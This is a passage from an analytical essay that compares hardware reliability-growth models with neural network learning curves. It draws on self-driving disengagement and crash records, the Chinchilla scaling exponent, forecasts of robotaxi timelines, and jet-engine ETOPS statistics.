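But engineers can raise the ceiling by changing the policy that sets it. If they keep returning to modes with weak fixes, μ in effect approaches 1, and with MS at 0.95 the ceiling rises from 4.2 to 20 times the initial MTBF. To go beyond that, they have to fix modes they had planned to leave alone. When the growth potential is too low, the National Research Council suggests a major redesign, which amounts to starting a new growth programme.

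### Noise from common cases

Training corrects a network on the same case repeatedly, but updates for other cases can disturb a correction before that case comes up again. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that this makes rare cases much harder to learn than the simple derivation implies.

The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. For each example or small batch of examples, it calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In the artificial task, 90 per cent of examples are of one common type with two equally correct labels, much as a driver may be able to pass an obstacle safely on either side. The other 10 per cent are rare cases with one correct label each, and the frequency of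 the i-th rare case falls as i^(−s).

Suppose the network already gives each of the two common labels a probability of one half, which is the best possible answer. Each common example has only one of the labels, so it still pushes the parameters towards that label, and a later example with the other label pushes them back. The pushes average to zero but rarely cancel, so their sum grows like a random walk, as the square root of the number of examples, n. If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push lies along the direction in which the network stores a rare case.

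A rare case with probability p appears about pn times, and its pushes all point the same way. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore roughly

pn/√(n/d) = p·√(nd)

The network learns the case reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

n ≥ 1/(d·p²)

A network needs 100 times as many examples to learn a case that is ten times rarer, whereas a hardware failure mode that is ten times rarer takes only ten times as long to appear. If d is 1,000 and a case makes up one in a million examples, the case first appears after about a million examples, but the network needs about a billion, including about 1,000 of that case, to learn it.

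The exponent follows as in the simple derivation. After n examples, the network has learned the cases with probabilities above about 1/√(dn), so the rank of the last one it has learned grows as n^(1/(2s)) instead of n^(1/s). The total probability of the remaining cases gives

error ∝ n^(−(s−1)/(2s))

This is half the exponent for perfect removal on first sight. With s = 1.67, the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.4, so a tenfold reduction in error requires 100,000 times as much data instead of 316 times as much.

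The algebra is simple to check, but the argument has gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer no training experiments to support it, and their claim that deep networks would do even worse is a conjecture. Their own solution to the artificial task also raises a difficulty, because the units that store rare cases switch off when a common example arrives. Units that are off receive no update, so common examples would stop disturbing them. The noise estimate therefore describes a network that hasn't yet learned to separate common inputs from rare ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't show how long that stage lasts.

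Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the argument. It published the essay and sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are its chief technology officer and chief executive. Their investor slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, contrast Mobileye's approach with Tesla's, in which one network learns the whole driving task from data. The essay accompanied the launch of two Mobileye tools, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail*. A companion essay, Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail*, presents a method called Scenario Boosting as better than scaling alone.

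If the 1/p² rule is right, targeted training that makes a rare case ten times as common in the data would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 100. This is a reason to check the evidence that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite for the derivation, though it doesn't make the derivation wrong.

### A misquoted exponent

That evidence is the "Chinchilla law", the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They reported a data exponent of 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives the unrounded value as 0.2849, and its own refit produced a higher exponent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, however, put the exponent below 0.1 and calculate that a hundredfold reduction in error would take 10^20 times the data.

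| Data exponent | Source | Data needed for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 10^20 times |
| 0.2849 | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | about 10 million times |
| 0.366 | *Chinchilla Scaling* | about 290,000 times |

The lower figure may come from Kaplan and colleagues. Their exponent of 0.095 describes the total loss, whereas Hoffmann's describes only the part caused by limited training. The total loss in Hoffmann's formula can't fall a hundredfold, because it can't go below 1.69. No single exponent is correct for all text, either. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports experiments in which the data exponent changed steadily with the entropy, or unpredictability, of the training text.

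Given its premises, the noise argument fits the correct figure better than the wrong one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe s = 2 as typical of natural language, which gives an exponent of 0.25 in their formula. But Michaud and colleagues' estimates of s for language, 1.08 and 1.24, would give about 0.04 and 0.10. Without a reliable independent estimate of s, we can't tell from a measured data exponent whether noise has halved it.

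### Faults that nobody has seen

A hardware fix mostly helps with failures whose cause engineers have found. In PM2, even perfect fixes can remove only the part of the failure intensity that comes from modes testing has already revealed. Engineers can sometimes remove more than that. After finding a cracked solder joint on one circuit board, for example, they might strengthen the same joint on every board, including boards that have never failed. PM2 has no separate term for such improvements.

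Training a neural network normally produces this kind of spillover. An update changes parameters that the network also uses for other inputs, so it can correct answers to inputs the network has never seen. Learning curves measure this effect, known broadly as transfer. Hestness and colleagues scored their models only on unseen examples, so all the improvement they measured came from transfer.

Transfer between cases can lower the error without making the curve steeper. Suppose rare cases come in groups of 100 that are equally rare, and learning any one of them teaches the network the rest. Each case then has 100 chances to be learned instead of one, which has the same effect as 100 times the data. With an exponent of 0.4, the error is 6.3 times lower at every point, but the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the groups tend to be larger or smaller for rarer cases.

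It is less clear how far transfer extends to the rarest cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the labels of their rare cases to be arbitrary, so learning one label doesn't help predict another. But many road hazards are related, and a network that has learned to brake for a ladder in the road may well brake for a mattress too. Their construction is therefore a worst case, and applies best to hazards that resemble nothing else in the data.

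### Changes that cause new failures

A redesigned part can fail in new ways, and the test, analyse and fix cycle includes a retest partly to look for these failures. PM2 assumes that corrective actions create no new failure modes. Suppose each fix removes 80 per cent of a mode's rate but introduces a new fault with 10 per cent of the original rate, which nobody fixes. The net fix effectiveness is 0.7, and with MS at 0.95 the ceiling drops from 4.2 to 3.0 times the initial MTBF.

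New functions also introduce new faults. The National Research Council notes that a system can become less reliable when developers add software modules during testing, or when someone modifies a system it connects to. For software, *Reliability Growth – Guidance* calls for programmes to plan regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests after a fix to check that nothing else has broken.

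The corresponding problem in a neural network is forgetting, in which training on some cases makes the network worse at others. Engineers can work on a connector without undoing the redesign of a seal, but a network stores what it has learned about many cases in the same parameters. The noise argument describes a mild form of forgetting that was calculated rather than measured.

Forgetting could make a learning curve level off, as a simple model shows. Suppose a memorising learner forgets any case it hasn't seen in the last million examples. It then knows only the cases in those examples, so its error stops falling at the value that a learner without forgetting reaches after a million examples. Further training only keeps its knowledge current. The learner memorises cases much rarer than one in a million when they appear, but at any given moment it has probably forgotten them.

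We can learn little about this risk from published learning curves. Hestness and colleagues trained a new model on each dataset, and each larger dataset included all the examples from the smaller ones. A company that updates one network using only its latest failures doesn't have that protection. It can reduce the risk by mixing old examples with the new ones. Hardware repair has no real equivalent, because nobody has to repeat an old fix to keep it in place.

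### Hours, updates and examples

Duane's horizontal axis counts the hours engineers have spent testing one changing system, while a learning curve's counts the examples given to each of several separately trained models. For language models, researchers can't just take the points from one long run. The training steps shrink on a schedule during a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run. A model taken from the middle of a long run is therefore worse than one from a run planned to end there.

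A training curve follows one model through its updates, so its axis most resembles Duane's. Kaplan and colleagues fitted such curves with a formula in which one part of the loss falls as a power of the number of updates. The formula worked poorly very early in training and best late on. They linked this power law to how the training method moves across the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the parameters. That explanation doesn't require rare cases and has no obvious counterpart in repair.

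When a model sees each example only once, the number of examples is proportional to the number of updates, so one axis can represent both. This is no longer true when the model goes through the same data repeatedly. Further updates may then reduce the loss for a while, but they can't expose the model to cases that aren't in the data. Similarly, running the same benign hardware test for longer won't reveal failures that occur only under harsher conditions.

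Another difference is that test hours become less informative as the system improves, because most of them pass without a new failure. In PM2's worked example, engineers could expect to discover about 47 correctable failure modes in the first half of a 10,000-hour test and 13 in the second. Training examples keep arriving with correct answers at the same rate, although more and more of them cover what the network has already learned.

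Hardware can also go for some time without improving. PM2's example assumes that engineers can fix a failure mode in a scheduled repair period only if it appears at least four months beforehand. The MTBF therefore rises in steps, from 25 hours to 42, 73 and 90. A network changes after every batch of examples without anyone having to diagnose the error, but this means nobody has identified a cause that they could then check for elsewhere.

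*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring the exposure of AI systems in service by units of use, such as miles driven or calls to the algorithm, instead of calendar time. This makes their failure rates comparable with those of hardware. Miles driven are still not equivalent to training examples, because a car can drive a million miles without anyone using the data to retrain its network.

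### Changing conditions of use

The rare-case derivation also assumes that each failure mode or case keeps the same frequency. Hardware planners know that this assumption fails when a system leaves the test site. In PM2's worked example, they allow for a 10 per cent drop in MTBF, from 90 hours to 81, when the system moves from developmental to operational testing, because soldiers may use it in ways the developers didn't and so reveal new failure modes. The 81 hours also include a margin over the required 65, which must be demonstrated with 80 per cent confidence.

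A typical learning-curve experiment keeps conditions fixed by drawing the training and validation sets from the same shuffled data. The resulting curve is cleaner than a hardware record but less informative about how the model will perform under other conditions.

Hong and colleagues argue that AI systems depend more on their operating environment than traditional software does. They treat the training set as part of the definition of that environment, so an object missing from the training data lies outside the conditions the system was built for. Many prediction errors come from such mismatches. A model can also deteriorate after deployment, even if its parameters stay the same, because the world around it changes. Hardware wears out physically, but a design can also become unsuitable when its environment changes.

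For these reasons, Hong and colleagues question a common assumption in software reliability models, that the probability of running without failure for a given period approaches 1 as testing continues indefinitely. They suggest that some errors may be intrinsic to an AI algorithm and impossible to remove. They cite a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that combines two independent failure processes, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate. If the constant rate were one failure in 10,000 hours, the chance of completing 1,000 hours without failure would never exceed about 90 per cent.

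This is a reasonable warning, but Hong and colleagues don't measure the size of the constant part. The idea also isn't unique to AI, since PM2 and IBM's model from the 1960s have a constant term too. PM2's floor comes from failure modes that engineers decide not to fix or fix only in part, so more money or a better design can lower it, whereas the floor in a language model's loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no better design can remove.

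However, a floor in the loss doesn't always mean a floor in the failure rate. When two manoeuvres are equally safe and drivers choose between them at random, a model can't predict the choice, so its average cross-entropy on those examples can't fall below 0.69 nats, but the car is safe whichever manoeuvre it takes. Situations that its training never covered would limit its reliability, as would those in which the right action depends on something its sensors can't detect.

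## Evidence from learning systems in use

Most attempts to fit reliability-growth models to systems containing neural networks use records from self-driving cars. Engineers keep changing the software while the fleet drives, and companies count both failures and miles, so analysts can treat these records much like those from a hardware test. But the cars also run conventional code, and the public records don't distinguish a rewritten rule from a retrained network, so they show only the combined effect of repair and training.

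### California's disengagement reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode and the safety driver takes over, because the car has signalled a problem or the driver thinks it is unsafe to continue. The companies also report how many autonomous miles each car drove each month.

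Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failure. A cautious driver may take over when nothing would have gone wrong, and a car may do something dangerous without the driver reacting. In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, Merkel (2018) also warned that companies might tell drivers to intervene less often if regulators made approval depend on the disengagement rate.

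The reports also leave out much of the exposure. They give the fleet's miles for each month but not its cumulative miles at each disengagement. Waymo also tested its cars in simulation, on private ground, and in Arizona, which did not require such reports. Its engineers presumably applied fixes from all this testing to the California cars, so the reported miles understate the testing behind any improvement.

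Caleb King, who develops reliability tools at the software company JMP, divided Waymo's disengagements since 2014 into about four phases. The fleet had six or seven a month in its better periods but almost 30 a month in 2021. King counted by calendar month, so heavier use of the fleet could explain part of the rise, although he found no strong overall link between monthly miles and disengagements. The cars, their software or their routes had probably changed, and a single growth exponent for the whole record would hide that change.

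### Curves fitted to disengagements

Merkel studied the two companies with the most test miles in California at the time. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles since 2014, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, about 141,000 since 2015. He plotted each fleet's total disengagements against its total distance, month by month, and fitted two curves from software engineering.

In the Musa-Okumoto model, failure intensity falls exponentially with the number of failures so far, μ:

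failure intensity = λ₀·e^(−θμ)

Here λ₀ is the initial failure intensity and θ sets how much each failure reduces it. In terms of distance T, this becomes

failure intensity = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θT)

The curve is almost level at first and eventually falls as 1/T, so it is not a power law, though part of it can look like one. PM2 uses the same form for failure modes that testing has not yet revealed. Merkel's other curve, the Gompertz model, is S-shaped, with failures accumulating slowly at first, then faster, then more slowly as they approach a fixed total.

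The Musa-Okumoto model fitted better than the Gompertz model. Its typical error was less than half as large for Waymo and about a third as large for Cruise. When Merkel then fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months to predict the rest, the Gompertz fit failed altogether. The Musa-Okumoto model predicted slightly too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but Merkel judged both forecasts broadly consistent with the data.

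These results are weaker than they look, because Merkel fitted running totals, which tend to look smooth for the same reason a Duane plot does. He also did not fit Duane's relation, so his comparison cannot show whether a power law would have fitted better.

Measured reliability growth also depends on which events count as failures. Merkel cites an earlier analysis by Favarò and colleagues in which Waymo's accidents up to 2017 rose linearly with distance, which implies a growth exponent of zero. Disengagements in the same programme were becoming rarer. The accident count was a poor guide to the software because safety drivers had prevented many accidents and other road users had caused some that Waymo could not have avoided.

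Min and colleagues (2022) had better data, because from December 2017 the reports identified the car involved in each disengagement. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe the method. For each car,

failure intensity = baseline rate on that date × miles driven that day

The baseline is the rate of disengagements per mile shared by all of one company's cars. Min and colleagues modelled it over two years with the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull growth curves and a flexible curve with no fixed formula. The Weibull curve can begin like Crow's power law, but an extra exponential factor limits the expected total number of failures. The baseline fell for both Waymo and Cruise.

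Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same two years of data with a simpler model. They totalled each company's disengagements and miles by month and assumed that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month, which makes the curve exponential in calendar time. The data include 479 disengagements. The intervals below are calculated from their reported standard errors.

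| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The rate clearly fell for Cruise and Pony AI. At these rates of decline, a tenfold reduction would take Cruise 32 months and Pony AI 16 months. For Waymo and Zoox, the data are compatible with no change, although Waymo already had the lowest rate and Zoox had driven only about 100,000 miles.

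The strength of the evidence for Waymo's decline depends on how much random variation the analysis allows for. In a Poisson process the variance of a count equals its mean, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice the mean, perhaps because of changes in routes or in the mix of cars. Ignoring this extra variation makes the decline look almost statistically significant. Pan and colleagues allowed for it and recommended further monitoring instead of claiming progress. But they used monthly totals, which omit differences between cars that Min and colleagues kept, so neither analysis settles whether Waymo improved. The two studies share an author and a dataset, so their agreement about Cruise is not independent confirmation.

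A decline that is exponential in months is also a power law in miles if the fleet's total mileage doubles at regular intervals. Pan and colleagues did not compare the two curves.

### A power law that fitted poorly

Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) fitted a power law in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*. They studied Waymo cars with safety drivers in San Francisco and separated the disengagements by cause. For software faults, they chose cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021. The disengagement rate first rose and then fell substantially after about six months.

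Crow's model can't reproduce this shape, because its failure intensity either always rises or always falls. It fit poorly against both days and miles. Jäger and colleagues concluded that they could not use the model for forecasting and suggested that a curve with a peak would be more suitable.

Disengagements caused by perception faults, in which the car fails to detect objects accurately, showed no improvement. After about 100 days the rate was almost constant, at roughly one per car every four years. The rate rose when plotted against miles, especially beyond 18,000 miles. This result is particularly relevant to neural networks because perception relies on them more than any other part of a self-driving car does.

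However, the horizontal axis may be the wrong one. Jäger and colleagues appear to have counted days and miles from the start of each car's service, but Waymo can improve the software of every car at once. A car that joins the fleet late starts with everything engineers learned from the older cars, so its age is a poor measure of how much its software has improved. Choosing cars that started at about the same time reduces this problem for software faults, but the perception data cover cars whose start dates span more than three years. Jäger and colleagues also had no record of software versions, so they could not check which changes came before the fall.

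### An image classifier retrained under attack

A laboratory experiment by Faddi and colleagues, published in 2025, comes closer to test, analyse and fix for a neural network alone. According to Zheng and colleagues, the researchers trained an image classifier on 50,000 small pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70 per cent. They then altered another 10,000 pictures using two standard attack methods designed to make the network misclassify them.

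The researchers tested the network on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, counted its mistakes and retrained it with the altered ones. They repeated the cycle for up to 30 rounds, varying the strength of the attacks. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered and improved as retraining continued.

Faddi and colleagues modelled the running total of mistakes by assuming that endless testing would reveal a finite number of failures, ω. In each round, every failure not yet found has some chance of appearing, which depends on the round and on test conditions such as the strength of the attack, the mix of attack methods and the network's learning rate. They fitted several versions of the model to the first 90 per cent of the data and used them to predict the last 10 per cent. The models tracked the failures better when they included the test conditions.

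None of these models is Duane's relation, and their assumption of a finite stock of failures is doubtful because an attacker can alter the same picture in countless ways, and retraining on one version does not guarantee a correct answer on the next. The forecast also covers only the last 10 per cent of a 30-round experiment. Three rounds are too few to distinguish a stock that is running out from one that is shrinking slowly.

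Another experiment bears on the rare-case derivation's assumption that failures occur independently. In a driving simulator, Zheng and colleagues injected errors into the modules that detect objects and observed the effect on the module that locates them. They report that a model in which one module's errors trigger errors in another predicted failures better than models that treated each module separately. A single correction could therefore remove several apparent failure modes, or a single new fault could create several.

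### Why agent logs are not enough

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, also fail repeatedly in use. An analyst could in principle fit the same models to unsafe tool calls or to actions outside an agent's permitted area of work. Pan and colleagues found no public field record that would allow this, mainly because collections of incidents seldom include exposure, the amount of use over which the incidents occurred.

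Incident counts don't show whether a system is becoming more reliable unless its hours of operation are also known. Suppose an agent causes 10 incidents in January and 20 in June. Its failure intensity halved if it ran for 1,000 hours in January and 4,000 in June, but doubled if it ran for 1,000 hours in both months. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm, held 878 incidents when Zheng and colleagues consulted it, but they point out that nobody can derive a probability of failure from them. The number of systems in use is unknown, and many incidents go unreported.

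A usable log would record task-hours or tool calls alongside each failure, with failure defined before counting begins. It would also record the version of the model and its tools, permissions and memory, because changing any of these can alter the failure rate. Pan and colleagues propose treating each retained update as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it. Companies that run agents may hold such logs privately. Controlled benchmarks can't replace them because researchers choose which faults to inject and how often, and those frequencies may not match those in ordinary use.

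### Crashes of driverless fleets

Once a company removes the safety driver, its failures include crashes that a person might have prevented. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. Its exposure had grown to 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to the sum of its published city totals. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter.

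When a fleet grows this fast, raw crash counts are misleading. Enrico reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

Waymo compares its crash rate with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The first row below comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the others from Waymo's updates at 170 million, 221 million and 271 million miles.

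| Total driverless miles | Fewer crashes with serious injury or worse | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployment | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 85% | not given | not given |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 221 million | 94% | 82% | not given |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

An independent study supports the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

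Waymo's injury crash rate is low, but the table does not show it continuing to fall relative to that of human drivers. The percentages are cumulative, like the MTBF on a Duane plot, and the reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent at both 170 million and 271 million miles. With a growth exponent of 0.4, Waymo's cumulative rate would have fallen by another 17 per cent over that distance, raising the reduction to about 85 per cent. The published figures imply about 185 injury crashes in all, probably enough for a change of this size to be visible. Expansion to harder roads could have hidden some improvement, but comparing Waymo with people driving in the same areas should remove part of that effect.

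The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 to 95 per cent, but Waymo's cars were in too few such crashes to support an estimate of a growth exponent. A 95 per cent reduction, equal to 55 fewer crashes, implies that they were in only about three. The figures for March 2026, 47 fewer crashes and a 94 per cent reduction, also imply about three. The percentage probably rose because the fleet drove another 50 million miles with few or no further serious crashes.

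Waymo's crash rate may also have a floor that its engineers can do little to lower, because it includes crashes that other people cause. Jäger and colleagues examined 21 collisions of apparently driverless Waymo cars in San Francisco between March 2022 and February 2024. In most of them, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo, and they judged Waymo to be at fault in five. If the other 16 were unavoidable, perfect driving by Waymo would have prevented less than a quarter of the collisions.

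### A forecast from an assumed exponent

Paul Perrone, the founder of a company that makes self-driving systems, used the Crow-AMSAA model to estimate when such vehicles will be in general use. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, projected that robotaxis would reach full revenue service in 2051 and broad commercial use in 2081. His formula for the rate of deaths after T miles, with the symbols changed to match those used here, is

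death rate = A·s·T^(−α)

where A sets the initial rate of fatal crashes and s is the average number of deaths in each. Setting this equal to a target rate and solving for T gives

T = (A·s/target)^(1/α)

For robotaxis, Perrone assumed that A is 0.0001, s is 2, the target is one death per 100 million miles and α is 0.4. The result is 20,000^2.5, or 57 billion miles. He reduced this by 10 per cent because robotaxis don't have to drive everywhere, and assumed a billion real and simulated test miles a year. Testing would then take 51 years, and adding time for a final test, production and regulatory approval gives a date of 2081.

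Perrone chose the exponent instead of estimating it from driving data, and the answer depends on it almost entirely.

| Growth exponent | Miles needed | Years of testing on Perrone's other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 195,000 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 × 10^10 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.4 |

All three exponents are within the usual range for hardware development. The model cannot be used to predict a date because it is consistent with anything from five months to 195,000 years.

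The other assumptions also have large effects. Raising s from 1 to 2 multiplies the required miles by 5.7. This is the main reason Perrone forecasts that robotaxis will arrive later than fully self-driving private cars, even though he treats robotaxi driving as the easier task. He also defines broad commercial use as fewer than one failure in a billion hours but calculates with one death in 100 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the hourly threshold is about 300 times stricter. Using it in the formula would raise the requirement to about 9 × 10^16 miles, or tens of millions of years of testing.

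Waymo's record is a rough check on the starting values. If T counts only its driverless road miles, Perrone's formula predicts at least 11 fatal crashes in the first 271 million, whereas the published figures imply only about three crashes with serious injury or worse. On that reading, his assumptions are too pessimistic for this fleet. But Perrone also counts simulated miles, and several billion of those would lower the prediction to the observed level, so the comparison does not test the exponent.

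The fleet's existence doesn't strictly refute the date of 2051 either. Waymo was already selling driverless rides when Perrone wrote, and he classed this as a limited pilot because it relied on remote staff and restricted areas. Mileage and crash figures don't show how often remote staff help. Still, a forecast is of little use for judging how quickly reliability improves if a service can cover 50 million miles a quarter without counting as properly begun.

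### The price of another nine

Engineers often describe reliability in nines. A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, argued in an October 2025 interview that every nine takes the same amount of work (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

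This appears to contradict Duane's relation, in which each tenfold improvement takes far more testing than the last. Whether it does depends on what counts as work. Let E be the total effort and w the effort that each nine takes. Karpathy's claim is then

failure rate ∝ 10^(−E/w)

while under Duane's relation the failure rate is proportional to T^(−α). Both can be true only if

T ∝ 10^(E/(αw))

Total exposure must therefore grow exponentially with effort. At α = 0.4, it must grow by a factor of 316 for every additional w of effort. If a team of constant size gains a nine every five years, its total test miles must roughly triple each year.

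That can happen for a while. Early test fleets are small, and a company can add cars, customers and simulators much faster than it adds engineers. Waymo's driverless mileage grew 271-fold in about three and a half years. With a growth exponent of 0.4, this would have cut the failure rate by a factor of 9.4, close to the factor of 10 that adds one nine of reliability.

The claim can also be interpreted in terms of failures instead of miles. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each failure reduces the failure intensity by the same percentage, so each additional nine of reliability requires the same number of failures. If most of the work is diagnosing and fixing failures, the work per nine is constant under this model, though other models give different results.

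| How failure intensity falls | Miles for each nine, compared with the one before | Failures for each nine, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially with miles | the same | one tenth |
| Musa-Okumoto, after long testing | 10 times | the same |
| Duane's relation, α = 0.4 | 316 times | 32 times |

Merkel's results give the middle row some support, since the Musa-Okumoto model described two test programmes fairly well. But testing Karpathy's claim would require data that cover at least two nines, measured in the same way throughout, and that include the effort spent. The disengagement data fall short. On Pan and colleagues' estimates, Cruise gained about three quarters of a nine in two years. Pony AI gained about one and a half nines, but that estimate is based on only 43 disengagements, and neither company's data include staffing or spending.

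Waymo's injury crashes do not show a steady gain either, since their rate relative to human drivers stayed the same over about half a year of further work. Crash totals are an imperfect test, though, because they include crashes caused by other people's mistakes, which no amount of work on Waymo's software will remove. The claim that each nine takes a constant amount of work can therefore apply only to failures engineers can fix.

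Exponential growth in exposure cannot last. Under Duane's relation with α at 0.4, Waymo would need a total of about 86 billion miles to cut its failure rate by another factor of ten. If its fleet doubled its annual mileage every year, it would reach that total in about eight years, but would then be driving nearly 60 billion miles a year. At its present pace of 200 million miles a year, it would need about 430 years. Simulation can supply more miles, but only of situations that its designers have thought of or the fleet has met.

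## What the service record of hardware shows about ultra-high reliability

A system with an MTBF of 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing and a growth exponent of 0.4 would have to improve by a factor of 10^7 to reach an MTBF of a billion hours. Under Duane's relation, this multiplies the test time by 10^(7/0.4), or about 3 × 10^17, for a total of roughly 3 × 10^20 hours. That is about 160 billion times the hours large airliners have flown since 1959, which Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts at 1.97 billion, excluding Soviet, Russian and Chinese designs.

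A more vigorous programme would also fall short, because the system would need a growth exponent of 1.1 to improve by a factor of 10^7 within those 1.97 billion hours, and measured exponents rarely exceed 0.7. Any hardware that has become ultra-reliable must therefore have started out much more reliable than this system, or improved in some other way.

### Engines on long overwater flights

Jet engines have one of the best-documented failure records in engineering, because regulators use it to decide how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest suitable airport. They count in-flight shutdowns per engine-hour. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the history of the distance limit. The basic limit was 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977,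 120 minutes in 1985, 180 minutes in 1988 and, on some North Pacific flights, 207 minutes in 2000.

Longer limits require more reliable engines. For a 120-minute limit, the world fleet of a given aircraft and engine must have no more than about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and for 180 minutes no more than 0.02. Beyond 180 minutes the target is 0.01, according to ICAO's *EDTO Course*, training material from the UN's aviation agency. The aircraft normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the regulator will assess it. Engineers then trace the cause of each shutdown and list corrective actions, so the approval process is a form of test, analyse and fix carried out in service.

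By 2006 the engines were well within these limits. Boeing's *Extended Range Operations* (2006) reports 13 engine shutdowns in a year of 209,400 long-range flights by its 767s, or about 0.004 per 1,000 engine-hours. The 777 had 7 in 153,900 flights, or about 0.003 per 1,000, which is roughly one shutdown every 333,000 engine-hours.

It is hard to tell whether the decline follows a power law. From 1995 to March 2006 the 777 had 64 shutdowns in 802,200 long-range flights, including 7 in the final year. Fitting Duane's relation to those two totals gives a growth exponent of 0.46, which would suggest a healthy development programme. But if the rate had never changed, seven or fewer of the 64 shutdowns would still have fallen in the final year about 6 per cent of the time. The record therefore fits steady growth only a little better than it fits no growth. At either rate, an engine shuts down about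 3,000 times more often than once in a billion hours.

### Two engines and one cause

An airliner can be much more reliable than its engines because it can fly on one of them. Let λ be the shutdown rate of each engine and t the hours needed to reach an airport. In any hour, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 2λ, and the chance that the other stops before landing is about λt. If the two failures are independent,

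rate of losing both engines = 2λ²t

With the 777's rate and a three-hour diversion, this gives 2 × (3 × 10^(−6))² × 3, or 5.4 × 10^(−11) double failures per hour. That is one double failure in 19 billion flight-hours, while each engine stops once in 333,000 hours.

Redundancy also makes reliability grow faster. If λ falls as T^(−α), then λ² falls as T^(−2α), so a growth exponent of 0.4 for each engine becomes 0.8 for the pair. A tenfold improvement then takes 18 times the exposure rather than 316 times.

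All this assumes that engines fail independently, but engines on the same aircraft share fuel, weather, pilots and mechanics. If one shutdown in 100 has a cause that also stops the other engine, double failures from shared causes occur at a rate of λ/100.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion time | Both engines fail independently | Both engines fail from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
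| 0.05 | 2 hours | once in 100 million flight-hours | once in 2 million |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | once in 420 million | once in 5 million |
| 0.003 | 3 hours | once in 19 billion | once in 33 million |

In the last row, shared causes produce more than 500 times as many double failures as coincidence does. Reducing these failures to one per billion hours would require that no more than one shutdown in 3,000 have a shared cause. The faster growth also disappears, because the rate of double failures from shared causes falls only as quickly as λ.

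One such failure occurred in 1983, when mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three stopped in flight, but the crew restarted one and landed. In 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after a loss of engine thrust, killing 260 people. Investigators had not determined the cause when Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) appeared. The FAA's 2007 rule restricts "dual maintenance" to reduce the chance that one mistake affects both engines.

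Identical software is an extreme case, since every copy contains the same faults. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a training session in 1981 in which a simulated emergency froze all four of the Shuttle's main computers at once. A backup system with separately written software took over. But switching to the backup would not have helped with another error, which engineers found in 1986 after it had flown on 24 missions. In certain aborts, that error would have left the steering jets without fuel.

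### Airliners as whole systems

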